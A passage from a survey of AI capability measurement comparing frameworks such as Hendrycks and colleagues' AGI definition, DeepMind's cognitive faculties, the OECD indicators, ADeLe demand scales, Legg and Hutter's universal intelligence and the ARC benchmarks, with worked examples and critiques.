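In Hendrycks and colleagues' general-knowledge domain, testers turn off search for commonsense questions and allow it for current affairs. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their products work internally, and the parts may be impossible to separate. People will also use the product with its tools, so a score obtained without them may be a poor predictor of how the product will perform.

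The paper acknowledges that a system might seem to become more intelligent because its developers added a better tool, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. It also acknowledges that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching instead of memory.

The paper's minimum requirement is that the human comparison group have the same tools. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't solve the second problem. If both sides can search, the test compares how well they search, and neither score measures memory. The paper leaves the decision to the designers of each test. Testing a system with and without its tools would show how much the tools contribute, if testers can turn them off.

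### Tests built on the framework

When DeepMind published its framework, good private tests existed for only some of the faculties. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties that were covered least: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Turn Bench won the prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of its designers, describes one set of its games, in which the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes halfway through, which may make the farm useless. In one game, the model Claude Haiku put five days into a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote "I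 must finish what I started" and went on building.

In the other set, the player has three creatures with unknown strengths and must discover which does best against each opponent. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept trying the others until about turn 13, when the strengths reversed. All five people who tested these games found them easy.

Games like these show where a plan goes wrong, unlike a percentage of correct answers. But five testers are not a representative sample of adults, so nobody can turn the results into percentiles. The designer also admits that the benchmark does not resemble real work or show that the results would be the same if the instructions were worded differently.

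*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers the same five faculties with 452 questions, most of them independent of the competition. A sixth, exploratory task came out of the competition. The questions adapt established experiments from cognitive science. The learning questions, for instance, test how a model generalises from invented words. Every question also checks how well the model monitors its own answers.

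DeepMind and the data science competition platform Kaggle have since published *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. It tests reliability rather than profiling the ten faculties, but it follows the advice to include easy tasks and keep some questions private. The 18 models could solve nearly all the questions given several attempts, but were much less consistent when they had to answer correctly every time, including when the question changed slightly. Most of the failures came from basic visual perception, where more reasoning time helped little, so GPT-5's weakness in visual perception was not unique to that model or that year.

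These are pieces of a profile. A full one would need all ten faculties, one system and one large sample of people.

### The OECD's indicators

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They consist of nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth is equivalent to human ability.

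The levels describe what a system can do, so they are absolute, unlike DeepMind's percentiles. Experts assign them by judging the available evidence. Their first ratings, based on evidence up to late 2024, placed the best AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. A minister can understand such a scale more easily than ten percentiles. But because there are only five levels, a system may improve a great deal without moving up. The first ratings also predate GPT-5.

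### What each list leaves out

| | Gardner | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily skill | One of eight | Left out, except moving a pointer | Part of generation | Two of nine |
| Social ability | One of eight | Spread over several domains | One of ten | One of nine |
| Self-knowledge | One of eight | No domain | One of ten | Part of one scale |
| Music | One of eight | Two points out of 100 | Partly covered by perception | No scale |
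| Memory and learning | No separate intelligence | Three of ten | Two of ten | Part of one scale |
| Speed | No separate intelligence | One of ten | Measured separately | No scale |
| Creativity | No separate intelligence | No domain | No faculty | One of nine |

Hendrycks and colleagues say they deliberately omit Gardner's bodily intelligence because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". But they apply this rule inconsistently, since they award points for a natural-sounding voice and quick reactions, which also depend on equipment. Burnell and colleagues exclude speed from their faculties partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, but they include control of a robot's body.

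*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses CHC theory to judge how general several AI programs are, and gives the sensory and motor abilities half the total weight, which shows that the theory doesn't require leaving them out. A program with none of these abilities could score at most 50%, whereas under the definition of AGI a machine that couldn't pick up a cup could still score 100%.

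Hendrycks and colleagues say that several of their domains include social ability. Understanding that someone would be angry belongs to common sense, reading a face to vision, and working out what another person knows to reasoning. These cover much of the thinking involved, but social ability nearly disappears from the profile. Working out what others know or believe is worth two points, so a machine that regularly offended its users could lose both and still get a nearly perfect score.

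DeepMind's researchers left creativity off their list because they doubt that anyone can measure it objectively. Creative work has to be good as well as original, and experts disagree about what is good, especially when the work is very new. The list instead includes some ingredients of creativity, such as the ability to produce many different ideas.

Each of these lists therefore partly reflects a decision about what matters. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this about their equal weights, and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. They point out that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be severely impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows that other ways of averaging can expose such an imbalance.

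### Questions the machine has seen before

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions on a public test. It gets those right and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 72% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6). People can cheat in the same way, but they are less likely to have seen the questions because they read far less text than a model is trained on.

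Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar new ones. If the memorised answers no longer help, the model's score falls back to 60%, and the 12-point drop reveals the contamination. They also reply that their definition specifies tasks, such as proofreading a long document, rather than a particular set of questions, so testers can replace a benchmark that has leaked.

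Because of this flexibility, two testers may use different questions and reach different totals. The paper allows for this and suggests that readers decide whether a tester's judgment is reasonable. But if someone gives a new model a score of 70%, it will be hard to tell how much of the rise from 57% is due to the model and how much to the tester.

DeepMind's framework relies on secret questions and an independent check of both the questions and the results. Secrecy gives better protection because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. The independent check is essential because outsiders can't examine a secret test.

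### Tests that psychologists validated on people

A test can also mislead even when every question is new. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning, shows a grid of patterns with one missing. When people with normal sight score low, it usually means they had trouble finding the rule. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same problems as written descriptions instead of images, which moved them from below most people to above most people. This suggests that much of what the test measured in these models was their ability to perceive the images.

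An engineer found something similar with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require finding a rule from examples. Enlarging the puzzles without changing their logic made models do much worse, though a person would hardly notice the difference. If a tester counted these failures as poor reasoning, the profile would show a weakness in the wrong domain.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that comparing different families of models requires separate evidence that the questions mean the same thing for each. The paper also reports that ranking language models by their scores on human psychological tests didn't reproduce their ranking by behaviour on related tasks. For sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the tests tended to rank lower on the tasks. This is a reason for caution about psychological tests in general, but it is less direct evidence about tests of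 ability, because those require a model to solve problems rather than profess attitudes it may not act on.

The reply of both groups is, in effect, to use more tests. Hendrycks and colleagues examine narrow abilities separately, so that a strength is less likely to hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues ask for several formats for each faculty, including text and images, which would have exposed the problem with Raven's matrices. They also call their list a starting point and expect machines to develop abilities that don't fit it. (Whether abilities such as working memory exist in machines in anything like the human sense is a further question.)

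*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises another objection, which more formats don't resolve, that the ten domains of the definition require a system to cover many areas but not to transfer what it knows to new conditions. Teachers assume that a student who passes a physics exam could also cope with slightly unfamiliar problems, but they base that assumption on experience with students.

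### The choice of comparison group

Hendrycks and colleagues chose pass marks that a well-educated adult should reach, without a sample of people to base them on. They concede that a score of 100 represents someone highly proficient in every tested area, which is a higher standard than having a degree. The top mark in one of the school examinations they use often puts a student in the top fifth of those who sit it. Few people would reach that level in history and physics and also do well at music, mazes and calculus. A machine that scores 90 may therefore have broader abilities than most of the adults who use it.

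DeepMind's sample avoids arbitrary pass marks, but the results depend on who is in it. A machine that outperforms exactly half of all adults would outperform only 37.5% of the sample ((50 − 20) / 80) if the sample left out the least educated fifth of adults and they happened to be the lowest scorers. The machine would drop from average to below average with no change in its ability.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median in one or more of the ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses. By that standard, most people have them too. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities correlate, which makes all-round strength more common, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. Most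 of the other ten hold down jobs and run households, so how far a machine falls below the median matters more than whether it does. A person with a below-average memory forgets some names, whereas GPT-5, which scored zero for storage, retained nothing from the conversation.

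## Measuring machines by what each task demands

A machine's percentile depends on the comparison group, and its benchmark score depends on the questions. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues instead rate how much of each ability a task demands, then find the level of demand at which a system starts to fail.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare this to the high jump. Suppose an athlete clears every bar up to two metres and knocks down every higher one. If 17 of the 20 bars in a competition are at two metres or below, the athlete's success rate is 85%. If only five are, it is 25%. The success rate depends on where the organisers put the bars, but anyone who knows the athlete can jump two metres can predict the result at a new height.

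A task for a language model can demand a different level of each ability. The preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2. If a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels too low.

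### The ADeLe scales

The method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover knowledge, including natural sciences and everyday knowledge.

The other two scales measure what makes a question harder or easier without changing the ability it requires. One is atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have already appeared in a textbook or on the internet. The other is volume, which depends on how long the task takes. Ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require better arithmetic. The researchers also record the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with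 four options.

ADeLe has no scale for working memory or speed, two of the ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. Zhou and colleagues write in their preprint that these concepts aren't very informative about AI systems.

Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5+. A written rubric describes every level and gives three example tasks. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the scales comparable, the researchers use a rule of thumb: each level is about ten times harder to reach than the one below. Nearly everyone can answer a question at level 1, about one person in ten at level 2, and about one in 10,000 at level 5.

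The scales are therefore absolute only in that a task's rating doesn't change when somebody tests a new machine or a new group of people. The unit still comes from an estimate of what people can do, and that estimate can be far off. One of the preprint's examples is a well-known test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The preprint suggests that predicting where Sally will look may be at level 4 on the scale for understanding other minds. By the rule of thumb, only one person in a thousand would get it right, but most five-year-olds do.

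The full set contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and rating each one on every scale takes 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so the whole job would have taken one person between 2,900 and 5,800 hours. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o instead. It received the rubric and a question, reasoned step by step and then chose a level.

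To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each question, and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 means perfect agreement and anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. The lowest value was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences. The check would have been more independent if the raters had not helped to develop the method.

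### From ratings to a profile

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on these questions. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate at each level of demand and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, so it has about a 50% chance of answering a question at that level correctly and a better chance at level 3.

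This model correctly answered 62% of the questions used to produce the curve. If a tester included each level 5 question 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. The ability also depends only on the model's own answers. Item-response models, by contrast, usually estimate ability and difficulty from a whole group of test takers, so their results can change when new systems are added to the group.

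The ratings help to explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. One of the smaller models, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Its results on four benchmarks, all supposedly tests of reasoning, are very different:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | What the questions demand |
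|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Typically levels 2, 1 and 0 in the three kinds of reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, but otherwise similar |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around level 4 in reasoning, sometimes 5 |

Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model reasons well, and someone who saw only the last might conclude that it can't reason at all. Both conclusions would reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the model's ability.

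Many benchmarks also test something other than what their designers intended. Zhou and colleagues expected a good benchmark to make a wide range of demands on the ability it is meant to measure and low demands on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but its demands vary most in how much text a model has to search for the relevant details.

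In the profiles of the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, and also at understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is less certain because it is based on only about 300 questions.

### Predictions for new tasks

A profile should also help to predict performance on new tasks. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program, called an assessor, for each language model. The assessor used a question's 19 ratings to predict whether the model would answer correctly, rather than simply comparing abilities with demands. The researchers compared it with two assessors that used the question's text. One worked from numerical representations of the words, and the other was a language model trained further to make these predictions.

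The table gives the chance that an assessor predicts a higher probability of success for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect predictions would give 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word representations | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
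| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The assessor based on ratings had no advantage over the trained language model on familiar tasks, but it predicted success better on new ones. On new benchmarks, its predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model. It also took four seconds to train on a laptop processor, whereas the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

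*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings to estimate, before a model answers a question, how likely it is to fail. At that point, someone could still send the question to a better model or a person.

The predictions were less reliable for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. The figure for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

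Good predictions also don't prove that there are 18 separate abilities. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues report that six of the 19 ratings predict almost as well as the full set. Even atypicality, volume and guessability, which are not abilities, predict fairly well on their own. Very few scales may therefore be enough for a user who only wants to know whether a model will succeed, but a developer needs more to find out why it failed.

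### Measurement layouts and the margin

Most tasks require several abilities at once, so it is hard to tell from one failure which ability was missing. If a robot doesn't fetch a ball that has rolled behind a wall, it may be unable to get round the wall, or it may lack object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. If it always fetches the ball when the wall is glass, it probably lacks object permanence.

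In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), John Burden and colleagues turned this kind of inference into a statistical method called measurement layouts. The method starts with a wide range of possible levels for every ability. It then calculates how likely the observed successes and failures would be under each combination of levels, and gives more probability to the combinations that fit the results. If the tasks reveal little about an ability, its range stays wide, so the tester can see how uncertain the estimate is.

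Prunty and colleagues use a version of this method in their Cambridge study of August 2026. For each ability that a task requires, they calculate a margin:

margin = capability − demand

They combine the margins into one number and put it into the usual item-response formula, together with an intercept:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(intercept + combined margin))

The intercept raises or lowers the chance on all tasks alike. Abilities that a task doesn't require have no effect.

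Suppose a system has capabilities of 3 and 1, and a task demands level 2 of both. The margins are 1 and −1. The chance of success depends on how the abilities combine, and with an intercept of zero there are three possibilities:

- If the margins are averaged, the strength makes up for the weakness. The combined margin is 0 and the chance of success is 50%.
- If the weakest ability decides, the combined margin is −1 and the chance is about 27%.
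- A "soft minimum" lies between the two. One takes e^−margin for each ability, averages the results, and takes the negative logarithm. Here the average of 0.37 and 2.72 is 1.54, so the combined margin is −0.43 and the chance is about 39%.

A setting called the temperature moves the soft minimum from the plain average, at 0, to the weakest margin, at very high values. The calculation above uses a temperature of 1, as the Cambridge study does.

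The choice matters a great deal to a developer who can raise only one of the two capabilities by two levels:

| | Margins | Average | Soft minimum | Weakest decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1 and −1 | 50% | 39% | 27% |
| Stronger ability improves | 3 and −1 | 73% | 42% | 27% |
| Weaker ability improves | 1 and 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

With averaging, the developer can improve either ability. Under the soft minimum, improving the stronger one is almost a waste of effort.

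### The Cambridge study

Prunty and colleagues wanted to help companies decide which work to give to AI. They began with 18 abilities from research on human cognition, divided into four groups: memory, control of thought and action, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated test questions from 22 benchmarks for all 18 abilities.

The researchers dropped two abilities, attention with inhibitory control and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), because the two raters hardly agreed on them. Many of the remaining 16 nearly always occurred together in the questions, so the researchers merged them into eight broader dimensions. After they removed questions with invalid ratings, 19,535 were left.

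Before testing real systems, the team checked the method on 20 synthetic agents, simulated test takers with known capabilities. They generated each agent's answers from those capabilities, then tried to estimate the capabilities from the answers alone. With a temperature of 1, the correlation between the true and estimated values averaged 0.84 across the eight dimensions, ranging from 0.76 for instrumental reasoning to 0.92 for semantic memory (knowledge of facts). With plain averaging, the lowest correlation was 0.61.

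The study uses a temperature of 1 for this reason. But it used the same formula to generate the answers and to interpret them, so the check shows only that the method works if real systems follow the formula. The study therefore provides no evidence that a machine's weakest ability limits it, and it leaves that question to future work.

The check also showed that a system with high capabilities and a low intercept gives exactly the same answers as one with lower capabilities and a higher intercept. When the researchers estimated a separate intercept for each agent, they recovered the shape of its profile well but learned almost nothing about its overall level. Sharing one intercept among all the agents solved this, but it also makes a system's level depend partly on the other systems in the analysis, which ADeLe was designed to avoid.

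The six real systems were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini from OpenAI. These are their average capabilities:

| Dimension | Average capability | Questions that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 5.59 | 99% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 42% |
| Language | 4.02 | 100% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 100% |
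| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 50% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 94% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 92% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 36% |

The profiles had very similar shapes, and scores varied more across dimensions than across model families. The averages for the eight dimensions ranged from 0.29 to 5.59, while the overall averages for the six systems ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall average, followed by Gemini 3 Flash. Their advantage came more from planning and control than from knowledge or language. In action planning, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25, while the next best system scored 2.37.

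Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another. If the rubric for object permanence assigned levels that were too low, every system would seem weak at it, and all the profiles would dip there. Some of the similarity in the profiles' shapes may therefore come from the scales. Comparing two systems on the same dimension is safer, so the finding about planning is more secure than the ranking of the eight dimensions.

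The second qualification is that the three weakest dimensions are also the hardest to separate statistically from other dimensions. A low score for instrumental reasoning may partly reflect a weakness in another ability that the same questions require.

### What employees say their work requires

To find out which abilities matter at work, the researchers surveyed employees in six broad fields, from warehouses to customer service. They kept 410 of 539 responses, excluding people who didn't finish, failed a quiz about the abilities or answered too quickly. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they imagined building a "robot helper", chose the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those five.

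Planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory (memory for practised skills) received the most points in nearly every activity. Partly for this reason, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated the most suitable system for all 18 activities. The exact scores depend on how one averages a system's abilities, but it stayed first under nearly every reasonable method.

The survey measured how important each ability is to the work, not what level of it the work requires. Reading is important both to a warehouse worker who checks labels and to a lawyer who checks contracts, but the lawyer has to read at a higher level. The suitability scores therefore show which systems fit an activity better than others, but not whether any of them is good enough to do it. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to try first, and would like to rate the demands of real work directly.

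### Language models as raters

In both projects, a language model rates the questions that researchers then use to test language models. This seems circular, but Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater isn't the system under test. It only applies a rubric that contains the judgment of human experts, and earlier studies found that such ratings agree well with human ratings.

In practice, some models both rated the questions and were tested on them. GPT-4o did both for ADeLe, where it was one of 15 models tested, and Gemini 3 Flash did both in the Cambridge study. ADeLe predicted GPT-4o's successes better than those of any other model. GPT-4o's work as a rater is probably not the reason, because it was just as much the most predictable model for the two assessors that ignored its ratings.

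The predictions on new benchmarks better answer the charge of circularity, because the benchmarks supply the correct answers and meaningless ratings would not have helped predict which systems get them right. The ratings may still not measure what their names suggest. The most useful single rating was for recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and it may predict success simply because raters score hard questions highly on it.

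Agreement with people is also least reassuring on the hardest questions. Zhou and colleagues' human raters sometimes disagreed because a task was beyond their expertise, and someone who can't solve a problem may also misjudge what it requires.

### Demands that occur together

When ADeLe questions that demand a lot of logic also demand a lot of mathematics, nobody can tell which demand caused a model to fail. A model that is bad at mathematics will then seem to be bad at logic too.

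Zhou and colleagues reply that two abilities are distinct if many conceivable tasks require a high level of one but not the other, even if such tasks are rare in current benchmarks. Only two pairs of their scales had correlations above 0.8. When they draw a model's curve for one ability, they leave out every question that demands a higher level of any other ability. For example, a question at level 2 in logic and level 5 in medical knowledge doesn't count towards the curve for logic.

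This removes the worst cases but keeps questions that demand the same level of both abilities. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the results still depend on which demands occur together in the test. The ability scores therefore depend more on the choice of questions than the comparison with the high jump suggests. Questions that mainly demand one ability would help, and the researchers want more of them.

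The Cambridge team merged the abilities that the questions couldn't separate. They stress that they did this because the same questions require those abilities, not because they are the same ability. Merging reflects the limits of the data, but it makes the profile less informative, because a developer can't tell from a low score on a merged dimension which ability to improve. When the researchers match systems to jobs, they also have to give every ability in a merged group the same level.

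### The missing top of the scale

Neither set has enough very hard questions. Zhou and colleagues say they have very few good questions at level 5 or above, and no question in the Cambridge study reaches level 5 on any of the eight dimensions. Prunty and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, but their method also contributes to it. They averaged two raters' scores and then averaged the scores for the abilities within each merged dimension, so a question that one rater put at level 5 for one ability could easily end up at 4.

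If a model succeeds on a test's hardest questions, it has at least the ability they demand, but the test can't show how much more it has. Some of ADeLe's ability scores are nevertheless above 5, because the researchers extended the curves by assuming that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20. The Cambridge study's average of 5.59 for semantic memory likewise exceeds the demand of every question in the test. Such scores depend heavily on the assumptions behind the curve, and the strongest models of late 2026 would need even more extrapolation than the models in these studies.

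Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the present ratings and adding a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, only for questions now at the top. This would extend the scale while keeping existing scores valid. Someone still has to write and rate those questions, and if each level can be answered by a tenth as many people as the level below, about one person in a billion could answer a question at level 10.

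Prunty and colleagues add a limitation that would remain even with harder questions. Their ratings describe what a task demands of a person, but a machine may do the task in another way. For example, human programmers rely heavily on planning and practised skills, while the authors think AI systems often succeed at programming by matching statistical patterns. A planning rating that is accurate for every human programmer could therefore be a poor guide to which programs a machine can write. They conclude that only a comparison with results from actual use can show where this happens.

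## The view that machines need categories of their own

A scale of task demands doesn't rank machines against people, but its headings, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, still come from research on people. Some philosophers and computer scientists would drop human categories altogether, because a list made by studying one species describes how that species happens to think.

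People who hold this view often use the phrase "space of possible minds", which comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes the minds that evolved on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and any minds that engineers might build. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

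Sloman later proposed mapping the space of possible designs and the space of "niches", or sets of requirements that a design may have to meet. A design can suit one niche and fail in another, so comparing two designs usually produces a list of trade-offs instead of a winner. Sloman also expected these spaces to contain abrupt breaks. For example, a program either can or can't make an exact copy of itself, whereas a vocabulary grows one word at a time.

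### Kelly's argument against the ladder

The American technology writer Kevin Kelly used a similar idea to argue against forecasts of superhuman AI in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Kelly argues that such a ranking has no scientific basis, since there are only separate measures for separate kinds of thinking. He concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

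The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on some is more capable, however the dimensions are weighted. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so it was the better model within those domains. Kelly's point holds when each system has some advantage, which is usually the case for two unrelated minds. If chance decided which was better on each of eight dimensions, one or the other would be better on all eight only once in 128 comparisons. But successive versions of a machine are related, and developers work on their weaknesses.

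Kelly therefore needs a further argument, that engineering always involves trade-offs. He argues that no machine beats an average person at everything physical, and that a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. That is true of chess, where Stockfish needs no general knowledge. But to be superhuman, a general system only has to beat people, not every specialised program. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, also finds the case against superhuman AI unconvincing.

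Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a more careful version. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a wide range of goals and environments. Any score calculated from a list of task types depends on how they are weighted, and another choice of weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different result. They call human thinking "familiar" and machine thinking "strange", and they are open that these terms describe similarity to us. Even people are narrow by their definition of general intelligence, since most of our plans would fail in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust.

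A strange intelligence should make mistakes that seem strange to people. An image program may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, and critics have taken such errors as proof that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which would look just as foolish to a being that wasn't fooled by them. They also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in which image programs responded consistently to features of the pictures that people can't see. By the same reasoning, a machine with a high IQ score may lack the other abilities that people with such a score usually have.

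The paper is less convincing when it relies on Gardner for the claim that human skills correlate poorly, because most evidence from mental tests contradicts him. Its argument about machines doesn't depend on that claim, since abilities that correlate in people needn't correlate in machines.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

One way to avoid human categories is to define intelligence over all possible tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. They define its universal intelligence, Υ, as follows:

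Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer can calculate, provided they never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
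- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is very simple in this sense, because a short program can print it.
- 2^−K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Almost everyone would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that bet on the simpler pattern, so they give simpler environments more weight.

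A toy version has only three environments. In the first, the agent earns its reward by pressing two buttons alternately. In the second, it guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two biased coins. The third is chess. Their complexities, invented for this example, are 2, 3 and 6 bits (real ones would be far higher).

| Agent | Buttons (weight 1/4) | Coins (weight 1/8) | Chess (weight 1/64) | Υ |
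|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Simple learner | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Learner with a chess engine | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.241 |
| Program that only alternates buttons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The simple learner scores 14 times as high as the chess engine. Legg and Hutter draw the same comparison between Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and a basic program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards. If someone changed the rules of chess, Deep Blue would be useless, while Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

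The last row shows that the formula favors success in simple environments as well as breadth. The button-presser comes first because the one thing it can do works in the simplest environment. It would probably lose this advantage if all environments were included, since the learner, unlike the button-presser, earns some reward in countless other simple ones. Skill in a complicated domain still counts for very little. In the toy version, perfect chess play adds only 0.016 to the learner's score.

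The formula doesn't need a human list of abilities, but somebody still has to choose the programming language in which complexity is measured, and the weights depend on that choice. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But a difference of four bits changes a weight by a factor of 16. If chess had a complexity of 2 bits and the button game 6, the engine would score 0.25 and the simple learner 0.08.

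Nobody can calculate the score exactly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that no program can work out the complexity of every environment, because it would have to know which programs eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the definition as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition to that of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. They also don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory input, so some learning algorithms might do better than people across all environments.

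### Chollet's efficiency and the ARC tests

The French computer scientist François Chollet also wanted to define intelligence without a list of abilities, but in a way that led to a practical test. In 2019 he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. A chess program that has played millions of games may be very skilled without being very intelligent in this sense. Chollet published the definition with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

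A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a third version of the ARC benchmark, made up of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the keys do and what the goal is. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go". They require only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and purposeful behaviour.

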